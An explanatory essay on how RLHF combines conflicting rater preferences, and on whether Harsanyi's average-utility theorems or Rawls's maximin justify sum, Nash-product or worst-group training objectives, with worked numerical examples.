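# Harsanyi's Utilitarianism and Rawls's Maximin as Grounds for Choosing How AI Training Aggregates Preferences

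## How a developer combines conflicting preferences when training an AI model

Companies train AI models such as chatbots partly on human judgement. They show people two or more answers to the same request, ask which is better, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones people chose. People often disagree. One person wants a blunt answer about a medical test result and another wants a gentle one. One finds a joke about religion harmless and another thinks the model should have declined to tell it. Since the developer usually offers everyone the same model, it needs a way to combine these judgements. It could aim for the largest total satisfaction, give priority to the group the model serves worst, or choose something in between.

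Economists and philosophers have argued about much the same choice for whole societies since the 1950s. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both asked what arrangement people would choose if they did not know their own place in it, and they gave opposite answers. Whether those answers can guide a developer depends partly on how the training works, so this section explains that first.

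### From raters' choices to a trained model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through the release of ChatGPT. RLHF is now one part of "post-training", the work a developer does on a model that has already learned to predict text, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Other parts teach the model to respond to questions, or reward it for solving problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. RLHF handles matters that have no answer key and on which reasonable people differ, such as tone, tact and how much to say.

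*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, using a method that later work treats as standard. The team hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, then trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate those examples. A model at this stage is called the *reference model*. It is competent but has not yet been trained on anyone's comparisons between answers. The contractors then acted as *raters*, ranking between four and nine answers from best to worst for each of roughly 33,000 prompts. Each ranking can be split into pairwise comparisons, six for four answers and 36 for nine.

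The next job is to turn comparisons into numbers. Developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry formula, which assumes that each answer has a hidden score *r* and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends on the two scores:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Raters should choose A 50% of the time if A and B have equal scores, about 73% if A scores one point higher, and about 95% if A scores three points higher. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change them. Comparisons alone therefore cannot determine where zero lies on the scale. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero themselves, and shifted the scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged 0.

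A *reward model* is a learned function that produces these scores. In practice it is usually a language model altered to output a single number in place of text. It takes in a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns r(x, y). The developer trains it by minimising, over all the recorded comparisons, the average of

−log P(chosen answer over rejected answer)

This quantity is close to zero when the chosen answer scores much higher than the rejected one, and it grows large when the rejected answer scores higher. Once trained, the reward model can score answers that no rater has seen.

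In the last step the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left unchecked, this goes wrong. The reward model is only an imitation of the raters' judgement, and with enough optimisation the language model ends up producing text that scores well for bad reasons. The developer therefore subtracts a penalty for straying from the reference model:

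maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models differ in the probabilities they give to possible answers, and β sets how heavily that difference counts. The ideal solution has a simple form, which the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses. The new probability of an answer is its probability under π_ref multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one.

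Because of that exponential, a small change in how the developer combines the raters' views can greatly change what users read. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write two answers, and one scores a single point higher. With β = 1, the trained model will write the higher-scoring answer about 2.7 times as often as the other. With β = 0.1, it will write it about 22,000 times as often.

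Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the AI model directly on the comparisons. Others replace many of the human raters with an AI model that judges answers against written principles. Neither change removes the disagreement. Halpern and colleagues point out that somebody still has to decide which principles to write down and what to do when they conflict.

### Why pooling everyone's labels is already a choice of rule

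The method so far assumes that each answer has one true score, which raters report with some error. Ouyang and colleagues screened their contractors, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room, yet any two contractors agreed only about 73% of the time. *TaP* (2025), a paper on generating preference data automatically, reports a smaller check in which three PhD students with similar backgrounds compared pairs of answers to 300 prompts and agreed nearly 80% of the time. To judge the assumption, we need to know whether the remaining disagreement comes from rater error or from real differences in preference, which these figures don't show.

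If 70% of the labels favour A over B, the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a score about 0.85 higher than B's. The gap is the same whether every rater is torn and picks A seven times out of ten, or 70% of raters firmly want A and 30% just as firmly want B. It is a fair summary of every rater's view in the first case but of no one's in the second. When raters are divided like this, fitting the reward model settles a dispute rather than measuring a shared preference, which makes it what Halpern and colleagues call "a form of preference aggregation".

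*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when a population is made up of several groups, the reward model learns a blend of their preferences, with each group weighted by its share of the labels. If a group supplying 80% of the labels prefers A nine times in ten, and a group supplying the other 20% prefers A one time in ten, the blend is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and A gets the higher score. The larger group may count four times as much only because the labelling firm found more such people to hire, without anyone at the company having decided that it should.

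Chakraborty and colleagues also showed the effect in an experiment with film reviews. Most raters cared about positive sentiment and hardly at all about length, while the minority cared about brevity and hardly at all about sentiment. A model trained on the pooled labels wrote glowing text and ignored brevity, although a short, glowing review would have pleased both groups. The setting is artificial, but it shows that pooling can neglect a minority's preference even when satisfying it would not bother the majority.

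Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, describe a case of conflicting interests. Half the population values answers A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. If the developer pools everyone's comparisons, every pair of answers splits 50–50, so the reward model can't distinguish the three. Chance may then select A or C, which leaves half the population with nothing. If the developer keeps the two halves' comparisons separate, B stands out as the compromise that gives everyone ½. But the two halves' values add up to 1 for every answer, so a developer who cares only about the total, and not how it is distributed, loses nothing by pooling here.

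Pooled labels are also hard to separate later. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from a single contractor each, to save money, so they could not record any disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, at first contained only the mean of five raters' scores, and that its makers released the individual ratings later.

Training on pooled preferences follows a rule for combining them. Under idealised conditions, it ranks answers as the Borda count, a voting method, would. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) argue in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that optimising an unweighted average also takes a position on how value should be distributed among people. Ouyang and colleagues had already questioned the average, suggesting that when a text mainly affects a minority group, the developer may want to give raters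 from that group more weight.

### Three objectives

The alternative is to keep track of who gave which label, learn a separate reward model for each group, and only then decide how to combine them. Write V₁(π) for the average score that group 1's reward model gives to the answers of a model π, V₂(π) for group 2's, and so on up to the last group, M. The developer can then choose among three objectives:

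- **Sum objective:** maximise V₁ + V₂ + … + V_M, or a weighted version of it.
- **Nash objective:** maximise V₁ × V₂ × … × V_M, with each score measured from a stated zero point.
- **Worst-group objective:** maximise the smallest of V₁, V₂, …, V_M.

A developer can keep the penalty for diverging from the reference model with any of these methods. Chakraborty and colleagues, for instance, combine it with the worst-group objective.

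Suppose two groups of equal size will use a model, and the developer has three candidates, X, Y and Z. Each candidate has a score for each group. A point means as much to one group as to the other, and a score of zero means the model is of no use to that group.

| Candidate | Group 1 | Group 2 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | **11** | 10 | 1 |
| Y | 6 | 3 | 9 | **18** | 3 |
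| Z | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | **4** |

Each objective favors a different option: X has the highest sum, Y the highest product, and Z the highest score for the worst-off group. Switching from Z to Y raises group 1's score by two points and lowers group 2's by one, so the sum rises. The product rises too, because it depends on proportional changes. Group 1's score rises by half and group 2's falls by a quarter, and 1.5 × 0.75 is more than 1. But the switch is worse under the worst-group objective, because the lowest score drops from 4 to 3 and group 1's gain doesn't count. Switching from Y to X raises group 1's score by four points and lowers group 2's by two, so the sum rises again. But group 2 loses two thirds of its score, and the product falls from 18 to 10.

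The three objectives belong to one family. Zhong and colleagues use a standard formula from welfare economics, with a parameter α that can take any value up to 1:

W = [(V₁^α + … + V_M^α) / M]^(1/α)

At α = 1 this is the ordinary average, which ranks models as the sum does. As α approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks them as the product does, and as α falls towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum. Lowering α gives more weight to those who have little. In the example, X wins when α is above roughly 0.52, Y wins between roughly 0.52 and −1, and Z wins below −1. A developer can therefore use objectives other than the three named ones, though most of the argument in the literature concerns those three.

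The Nash objective needs its stated zero point because moving the zero can change the winner. Adding 10 to every score in the table changes the products to 220 for X, 208 for Y and 196 for Z, so X wins instead of Y. The same change does not affect which option wins under the sum or the minimum. Bradley–Terry comparisons do not determine the zero point, so Zhong and colleagues add a fixed constant to all rewards to keep them positive. They acknowledge that a different constant might lead to a different model.

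### Choosing without knowing who you will be

The developer cannot tell from the table which column should matter. Asking the two groups will not help much, because members of group 1 have an obvious reason to recommend the sum and members of group 2 the minimum. Harsanyi and Rawls each proposed a way to avoid this sort of partiality.

Rawls called his imagined situation the *original position*. In it, people choose principles for their society under fair conditions, behind a *veil of ignorance*. They do not know who they will be, including their wealth, ethnic group and position in society. In Rawls's version they do not even know their own idea of a good life, so nobody can favour a principle because it happens to suit them. Rawls coined both terms and built *A Theory of Justice* (1971) around them, but Harsanyi had already used the same basic idea in papers of 1953 and 1955. Harsanyi argued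 that a rational person in this situation would choose the arrangement with the highest average utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is for someone. Rawls argued that people would first secure equal basic liberties for all and fair access to positions, and would then accept social and economic inequalities only where these most benefit the least advantaged.

Applied directly to the example, Harsanyi's answer selects X, because with a fixed number of people the highest average is also the highest sum. Engineers tend to borrow the part of Rawls's view that puts the worst position first, and that rule selects Z. Y, which has the highest product, also has defenders, but the case for maximising the product came from bargaining theory.

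Researchers who design training methods already use such arguments. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites a theorem of Harsanyi's to justify adding up users' utilities. It concedes in a footnote that the theorem is about preferences among gambles, whereas the paper's utilities are for outcomes that are certain. Chakraborty and colleagues take the worst-group objective from what they call the egalitarian principle in social choice theory.

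Harsanyi's and Rawls's arguments may not apply to AI training, because they concern *life prospects*, meaning how well a person's life as a whole can be expected to go in a given position. A rater is paid to compare two pieces of text, which are often replies to a stranger's request. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether the resulting labels always express a preference. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of the prompts.

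A developer who wants to justify X or Z by what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance therefore has to answer two questions. The first is which of the two arguments is better in its original setting, where people choose principles for a society they will have to live in. The second is whether either argument still holds when the developer is combining raters' preferences about what a model writes.

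## Harsanyi's argument from an equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi regarded a choice made without knowing one's own place in society as a moral judgement. He also saw that such a choice is a gamble, and that economists had recently worked out how a rational person values gambles. He combined these ideas to arrive at average utility, a result economists call the *impartial observer theorem*.

William Vickrey, another economist, published the idea first. In one informal paragraph of a 1945 paper, he asked which economy a person would join if they had an equal chance of taking each member's place. In 1960 he described this person as a would-be immigrant comparing countries. Mongin (2001) recounts in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* that Harsanyi presented the argument in a two-page note without symbols in 1953, restated it briefly in 1955 and set it out formally only in a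 1977 book. Daskal (2015) reports in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity* that Harsanyi said he had worked independently of Vickrey.

Vickrey's immigrant does not know what income they will have, but keeps their own tastes, including their attitude to risk. A cautious immigrant will prefer a country where incomes are nearly equal, while a bolder one may prefer a country with a few large fortunes. Vickrey's argument therefore gives everyone the same ranking only if everyone has the same attitude to risk, an assumption that the economist Prasanta Pattanaik criticised in 1968. Mongin adds that someone who judges every life by their own tastes is too tied to their own point of view to be impartial. Harsanyi tried to avoid both problems in a 1955 footnote, where his observer takes on each person's "subjective attitudes and tastes" along with their income. An observer who hates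 opera must therefore count a free ticket as a good thing when imagining life as an opera lover.

In Harsanyi's view, each of us has two sets of preferences. *Personal preferences* are the ones we ordinarily act on, and they give special weight to ourselves and the people we love. *Moral preferences* are the ones we would have if we had an equal chance of being anyone. A landlord may personally want rents to rise but morally prefer a law that caps them.

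### Four premises and a short proof

The mature version of the argument has four premises:

1. The observer has an equal chance of being each person in the society.
2. In each position, the observer takes on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances.
3. The observer's choices among gambles obey expected utility theory.
4. When imagining being a particular person, the observer ranks gambles exactly as that person does.

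The third premise comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that if someone's choices among gambles are consistent in certain ways, we can assign a number to each outcome so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value. These numbers are *von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utilities*. If someone is indifferent between a week in Rome for certain and a coin toss between a week in Paris and a week at home, then Rome's number is halfway between the other two. The fourth premise, which Harsanyi called the principle of acceptance, is that the observer may not overrule people about what is good for them.

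The proof takes a few lines. Write v(x, j) for the observer's vNM utility for living in society x as person j. If the society has n people, then by premises 1 and 2 choosing x means accepting a gamble with n possible outcomes, each with probability 1/n. By premise 3, the value of that gamble is its expected utility:

W(x) = (1/n) × [v(x, 1) + v(x, 2) + … + v(x, n)]

By premise 4, the observer ranks gambles about life as person j just as j does. So v(x, j) is also a vNM utility function for j, and we can write it as U_j(x):

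W(x) = (1/n) × [U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U_n(x)]

The right-hand side is the average of everyone's utility, so the observer prefers the society with the highest average, a rule called the *average utility principle*.

None of the premises is about adding up different people's welfare. The sum appears because a gambler adds up the values of a gamble's possible outcomes, and here those outcomes are different people's lives. A rule for how one person should handle risk therefore becomes a rule for trading one person's interests against another's. Harsanyi also proved a theorem that gives a weighted sum of utilities without a veil of ignorance.

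### What the observer chooses in the running example

We can apply this to models X, Y and Z by treating each group's score as the utility of each of its members. The last two columns show the observer's expected utility, first when the groups are equal in size and then when group 2 makes up 90% of the people.

| Candidate | Group 1 | Group 2 | Equal groups | Group 2 is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
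| X | 10 | 1 | **5.5** | 1.9 |
| Y | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 | **4** |

With equal groups, the observer has a 50% chance of scoring 10 under X and a 50% chance of scoring 1, for an average of 5.5, which is higher than the alternatives. When group 2 is 90% of the population, the chance of scoring 10 under X drops to 10%, and the average falls to 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. Harsanyi's observer then selects Z, because most people belong to the group that Z serves best. The worst-group objective also selects Z, but it would do so whatever the sizes of the groups.

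The observer's choice switches from X to Z as group 2's share of the population passes two thirds, the point at which all three candidates average 4. Y never wins outright, because moving from Z to Y and moving from Y to X both give group 1 two points for every point group 2 loses, so an observer who accepts one move will accept the other.

The argument therefore weights groups by head count, and it favours the better-served group only when that group is large enough. Adding one score per group would instead give a tenth of the population as much weight as the other nine tenths. Pooling labels weights each group by its share of the labels. Either method matches Harsanyi's only when its weights equal the groups' shares of the population.

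### Can anyone have preferences about being someone else?

The observer needs to compare lives that differ in tastes as well as circumstances. Hammond (2013), in *Extending the Original Position*, describes two people, one devoted to cricket and the other to baseball. The observer has to choose whether to become the cricket lover sitting through a baseball game or the baseball lover sitting through a cricket match. The choice depends on how bad the game would be for each of them, not on the observer's own opinion of either sport.

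Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, doubt that people can empathize to this extent. Alice can perhaps take on some of Cleopatra's traits, or some of Shakespeare's, but presumably not all of them and not the same ones for both. They also find it unclear who is left to make the judgement if the observer sets aside every preference of their own. They think Harsanyi begged the question by asserting that people have moral preferences alongside their personal ones, since the dispute is about whether anyone could form such a preference.

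Harsanyi's later formulation partly answers this. The observer asks whether they would prefer to live in a certain position under the influences that produce another person's tastes, such as wealth or upbringing, and doesn't have to become that person. Mongin thinks this avoids the puzzle because the preference clearly still belongs to the observer. People do have preferences of roughly this sort. Someone may wish they had grown up in a musical family, knowing that they would then have cared about different things. But such a wish concerns a limited change to one's own life, while the theorem requires a complete ranking of every combination of social position and tastes.

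### Would all observers agree?

Harsanyi wrote in 1955 that the average follows "without any additional ethical postulates", as quoted in the forum post *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism*. But the proof above concerns a single observer. Mongin shows that for everyone to have the same ranking, Harsanyi needs a fifth premise, that all observers have the same preferences about being other people. Without it, each observer still maximises an average, but the averages may differ.

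Two observers can satisfy all four premises and still choose differently among X, Y and Z when the groups are equal in size. The first thinks a point matters equally to both groups, gets averages of 5.5, 4.5 and 4, and chooses X. The second thinks a point matters three times as much to someone in group 2, so group 2's scores become 3, 9 and 12. The averages are then 6.5, 7.5 and 8, and the second observer chooses Z. Multiplying group 2's scores by three does not change how its members rank any gamble, so premise 4 gives no reason to prefer one observer's scale to the other's.

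The example originally avoided this problem by stipulating that a point means as much to one group as to the other. That stipulation is an *interpersonal comparison*, a judgement about how one person's gain or level of utility compares with another's, and people's own choices among gambles do not supply it. Hammond shows that someone who could choose each person's utility scale freely could make any one person a dictator by shrinking everyone else's utilities until they hardly counted.

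Hammond proposes to find each observer's scale by letting them choose among unequal chances of being different people. Suppose a score of zero is equally worthless to everyone. The second observer above would be indifferent between being a member of group 1 with a score of 4 for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of being a member of group 2 with a score of 4 and a two-in-three chance of scoring zero. The first observer would reject that gamble. These choices show how each observer compares the two groups, but Hammond's method does not make the observers agree.

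Harsanyi thought that they would agree if they knew enough, because similar causes produce similar tastes. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, wrote the utility of person i in position A as

U_i(A) = V(A, R_i)

where R_i lists the characteristics that explain i's tastes, including genetic make-up, education and life experience. The function V stands for the laws of psychology. It is the same for everybody, because R_i already contains everything that makes one person's tastes differ from another's. Two observers who knew V and R_i would therefore give the same answer about how well i does in A.

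Harsanyi accepted that nobody knows V at all well. He expected significant errors about people from very different cultures, and admitted that some comparisons may be impossible. For example, an outsider may be unable to tell whether people who claim to get great joy from an esoteric kind of abstract art really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. But he thought that few moral or political decisions depend on such cases, and that a judgement can be mistaken without being meaningless. In his 1992 paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he compared the observer to a historian with strong political views who tries to write fairly about the past. The historian will not succeed completely but can come reasonably close.

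Mongin's main objection would stand even if psychology were complete. Observers who knew all its laws would make the same predictions about how satisfied each person would be in each position, but they could still disagree about whom they would rather be. Mongin adapts a fable by La Fontaine about a rich, worried banker and a poor, cheerful shoemaker. Each might understand perfectly what the other's life is like, including the other's tastes, and still prefer it to his own. The philosopher John Broome had objected on related grounds, arguing that a cause of preference is not an object of preference. An observer can include the banker's upbringing in the description of what they are choosing, but their own upbringing will still affect which life they choose.

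The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm defended the opposite view, that people share "fundamental" preferences once we describe their circumstances and characteristics fully enough. Hammond sketches a mathematical framework in which a person's characteristics could be both causes and objects of preference, but concludes that nobody has shown all observers would share one ranking.

Mongin's objection seems right. Each observer can still add and average, but Harsanyi no longer has a reason to think that they will all compute the same average. One response, which Adler adopts in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, is to let observers differ and base comparisons between people on the views of many sympathetic observers. Another is to treat well-being as an objective quantity that observers can estimate, whatever lives they would prefer for themselves. Mongin finds this fairly plausible,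 but von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about preferences, so it no longer explains why the observer should average these quantities. A supporter of Harsanyi would need another argument for averaging them.

### The premises about chance and risk

Rawls rejected premise 1, because he thought that people behind the veil have no grounds for assuming an equal chance of being anybody.

Premise 3 is why the theorem ends in a sum. Pattanaik pointed out that the premise also gives the observer a particular attitude to risk, and attitudes to risk are a matter of taste. One reasonable observer may accept more risk than another over who they will be. Taking on other people's tastes does not settle which attitude is right, since those people differ about risk too.

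Some economists have therefore revised the premise. Mongin and Pivato describe work by Simon Grant and colleagues, who separate two kinds of chance that Harsanyi treated alike: uncertainty about what will happen to a given person, and uncertainty about which person you will be. An observer may be more cautious about the second. The result is still a sum, but each person's utility first passes through some increasing function f:

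W(x) = f₁(U₁(x)) + f₂(U₂(x)) + … + f_n(U_n(x))

Suppose f is the square root for everybody and the two groups are equal in size. Adding f for one member of each group gives about 4.16 for X, 4.18 for Y and 4 for Z, so Y wins narrowly. Moderate extra caution about who one will be is thus enough to overturn the choice of X, even if the groups' sizes and the way the observer compares their scores stay the same.

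Utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense summarise choices among gambles. The economist Amartya Sen objected that they need not measure how well off anyone is, which is what a utilitarian wants to add up. His objection applies equally to Harsanyi's theorem, which does not use a veil of ignorance.

### Which preferences Harsanyi wanted to count

Premise 4 requires the observer to accept people's preferences, but Harsanyi limited which preferences count. In the 1992 paper, he argued that ethics should count people's *informed preferences*, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them, rather than their *actual preferences*, which show in what they say and choose. He gave the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he wrongly believes that it works better than medicine A. On Harsanyi's view, ethics should count Ron's informed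 preference, which is for A.

He also left out preferences he considered spurious, such as those of people who wash their hands dozens of times a day under a compulsion they would gladly be rid of, or who talk themselves into liking whatever is fashionable. Drug addiction was a harder case for him, because an addict has real reasons both to quit and to continue. Harsanyi accepted the addict's own considered judgement. If an addict decides after careful thought that they would be better off without the drug, and seeks medical help, then quitting is their informed preference even if they keep giving in. If they decide after equally careful thought that they are better off continuing, he would count that preference instead.

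Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objects to this filtering. Heath finds it inconsistent for Harsanyi to base his theory on how people choose under uncertainty yet exclude choices that seem to result from rashness or strong excitement, and considers the exclusion potentially hostile to individual freedom. Harsanyi's position partly addresses the worry about freedom. He held that we must judge another person's interests by that person's own informed preferences, never by ours, and that society may forcibly stop people from harming themselves only when the damage would be utterly intolerable or would seriously hurt bystanders. For example, we may refuse to buy an alcoholic another drink, but we may not use force to stop them from buying one.

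The charge of inconsistency is harder to dismiss. Nobody can observe an informed preference directly, and Harsanyi called it a "theoretical construct". He suggested inferring it from a person's other preferences, or from what knowledgeable people want in a similar position. Both methods work well for Ron, since almost every patient wants the medicine that cures them. They work less well where informed people disagree, as they do about how blunt a chatbot should be. A rater's label records an actual preference, which may not be an informed one.

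Harsanyi also excluded antisocial preferences, such as a malicious or envious wish to see others do badly, and this can change the result. Suppose that 4 of the 10 points group 1 gets from X come from its members' pleasure at seeing group 2 poorly served. If the observer removes those points, X's average with equal groups falls from 5.5 to 3.5, which is below Y's 4.5.

Better information would not remove these preferences, since a spiteful person can know all the facts. The four premises do not exclude them either. An observer who might turn out to be the spiteful person, with that person's tastes, has a reason to count the pleasure of spite. Harsanyi therefore needed a separate moral judgement to exclude that pleasure, which makes his theory more attractive but weakens the claim that average utility follows from impartiality and rational choice alone.

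His 1992 paper goes further and excludes all "external preferences" from social utility. These are preferences about other people's lives, including kind ones. Economists often make the same simplification. *What is the general Welfare?* (Manski, 2025) quotes the economist Marc Fleurbaey's explanation that the distribution of resources would otherwise depend on how much benevolence and malevolence people happen to feel. If kind preferences counted, a person with many well-wishers would get a larger share than an equally needy person with none.

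Manski disagrees with the practice because many people care about equality or fairness for its own sake. He argues that a measure of social welfare that claims to express people's values should include these concerns. Under his approach, a member of group 1 who dislikes how badly X serves group 2 could count that against X. Harsanyi's observer would count only what X does for each person's own life.

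## Harsanyi's argument from consistency and unanimity

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) also gave an argument for adding up utilities that does not require anyone to imagine being someone else. It assumes that a ranking of policies for a society should be as consistent as a rational person's choices among gambles, and that it should follow the members' preferences whenever they all agree. Harsanyi proved that only a weighted sum of the members' utilities meets both conditions.

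Economists call this the *aggregation theorem*, and AI researchers usually cite it to justify the sum objective. Harsanyi thought it revealed less about the nature of morality than his argument from an equal chance of being anyone did, but that it had the advantage of resting on "much weaker—almost trivial—philosophical assumptions" (quoted in Mongin and Pivato). Most of the later dispute is about whether these assumptions are trivial.

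### The three premises

The theorem concerns gambles over outcomes for a whole society. A new tax or a new chatbot counts as a gamble if nobody knows for certain how it will work out, and everyone agrees on the probabilities. There are three premises:

1. Each person's ranking of these gambles obeys the vNM axioms.
2. The social ranking of the same gambles obeys them too.
3. The social ranking respects unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is society. If at least one person prefers the first gamble and nobody prefers the second, society prefers the first.

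It follows that, for every gamble p,

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + a_nU_n(p) + b

where W is society's vNM utility, U₁ to U_n are the individuals' vNM utilities, and the weights a₁ to a_n are all positive. The constant b makes no difference to the ranking.

Of the vNM axioms, *independence* matters most in what follows. If one gamble is better than another, mixing each with the same chance of a third gamble does not change which is better. As a result, a coin toss between two equally good outcomes is as good as either of them.

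### A proof for two people

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) uses an example with fruit to prove the theorem. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so we can set each person's utility at 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Ann's utility for an apple is *a*, which means she is indifferent between an apple and a gamble that gives her a banana with probability *a* and a coconut otherwise. Bob's utility for a strawberry, *s*, is defined the same way. Society's utility is 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts. We want to know how good it is for society if Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry.

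Compare two coin tosses:

- **Together:** on heads Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry, and on tails both get coconuts.
- **Apart:** on heads Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut, and on tails Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

Ann has a 50% chance of an apple in both tosses, and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry in both. Neither cares which toss takes place, so by premise 3 society doesn't either. By premise 2, the value of each toss to society is the average of its two outcomes:

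½W(apple, strawberry) + ½W(coconut, coconut) = ½W(apple, coconut) + ½W(coconut, strawberry)

Two coconuts score 0, so

W(apple, strawberry) = W(apple, coconut) + W(coconut, strawberry)

Now suppose Bob gets a coconut whatever happens. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a chance a of a banana, and Bob is unaffected, so society is indifferent as well. Therefore W(apple, coconut) is a × W(banana, coconut). The same reasoning applies to Bob. If we write w_A for W(banana, coconut) and w_B for W(coconut, banana), the result is

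W(apple, strawberry) = w_A × a + w_B × s

The sum comes from comparing the two tosses. In one, Ann and Bob are lucky or unlucky together, and in the other exactly one of them is lucky. Ann and Bob each care only about their own fruit, so they are indifferent between the tosses, and by premise 3 society must be indifferent too.

The proof also assumes that any fruit for Ann can be paired with any fruit for Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi relied on this assumption but did not state it until 1992, nine years after the philosopher Michael Resnik had pointed it out. The assumption fails for a developer choosing among X, Y and Z, because no candidate combines the 10 that X gives group 1 with the 4 that Z gives group 2. The theorem still holds without the assumption, but the weights may not be unique.

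### From some weights to equal weights

Harsanyi's original version used only the first half of premise 3, about indifference, which allows negative weights. For example, a society that ranked gambles by U₁ − U₂ would be indifferent whenever both people were, yet it would count every harm to the second person as a gain. The second half of the premise rules this out by requiring every weight to be positive.

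Positive weights need not be equal. Suppose the scores of X, Y and Z are vNM utilities. X has the highest total with equal weights, and Z does if group 2 counts three times as much as group 1. The three premises allow both rankings. They do not allow a developer to rank Y above both X and Z, because no weights give Y a higher total than both.

To derive equal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This principle requires interpersonal comparisons, which the three premises do not. Harsanyi accepted in 1955 that different observers might weight people differently. He later proposed choosing each person's utility scale so that the weights are equal. This is always mathematically possible, but Mongin and Pivato object that no premise justifies it, and they regret that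 he gave up his earlier view.

The theorem also doesn't specify whose utilities belong in the sum. *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem*, an essay on using the theorem to choose charitable causes, observes that many of the biggest disputes about utilitarianism are about who counts, such as whether to include animals or people not yet born. An AI developer faces a smaller version of this question, since raters, users and the people affected by a model's answers are not the same group.

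### What the other objectives give up

Suppose one outcome gives the two groups scores of (1, 0) and another gives them (0, 1). The lowest score in each is 0, so the worst-group objective ranks them equally. If a coin toss decides between them, each group's expected score is 0.5.

If the developer calculates each group's expected utility and then takes the minimum, the toss scores 0.5, higher than either outcome. That violates independence, which requires a toss between equally good outcomes to be no better than either. The Nash objective also violates independence, because the product is 0 for each outcome and 0.25 for the toss.

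The developer could instead take the minimum after the coin lands. The toss then scores 0 and independence holds, but unanimity fails. For example, the developer might have to choose between a sure (4, 4) and a toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10). The lowest score is 4 in the first case and 0 in the second, however the coin lands, so the developer chooses (4, 4). But both groups expect 5 from the toss and prefer it.

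A milder concern for equality leads to the same conflict. Mongin and Pivato compare a coin toss between (9, 81) and (81, 9) with a coin toss between (25, 64) and (64, 25). Both people expect 45 from the first and 44.5 from the second, so both prefer the first. But if society adds the square roots of the two scores after the toss, it gets 3 + 9 = 12 from the first and 5 + 8 = 13 from the second, so it prefers the second.

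Overriding people has some justification here. Everyone choosing between (4, 4) and the toss knows that the toss will leave one group with nothing, and the two groups agree only because neither knows which group that will be. According to Mongin and Pivato, the legal scholars Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico observed that judging outcomes afterwards typically leads a society to spend more on preventing disasters such as pandemics and terrorist attacks, which pose a small risk to everyone but severely harm a few people.

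The usual worst-group and Nash objectives for AI break the independence axiom instead. A language model picks its answers partly at random, and these objectives combine V₁ and V₂, which are already averages over those answers. The worst-group objective also does not fully satisfy unanimity, since it scores (4, 4) and (9, 4) equally, although a tie-breaking rule would fix that.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues that if such an AI obeys the vNM axioms but does not maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, it may make a choice that is worse for everyone. This is correct given the axioms, but a developer can also avoid unanimous losses by giving up the independence axiom. The case for a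 weighted sum therefore depends on whether society has to obey that axiom.

### Is a coin toss fairer?

The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that it does not. Epstein and Segal retell his example in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (1992). A government has one indivisible good and two people with equal claims to it. It can give the good to A, or toss a coin to decide whether A or B gets it. The total utility is 1 either way, and independence requires the government to be indifferent. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives B a fair chance.

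A court took a similar view in the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a ship sank in 1841. The judge held that the victims should have been chosen by lot, because drawing lots treats people with equal rights equally and guards against partiality.

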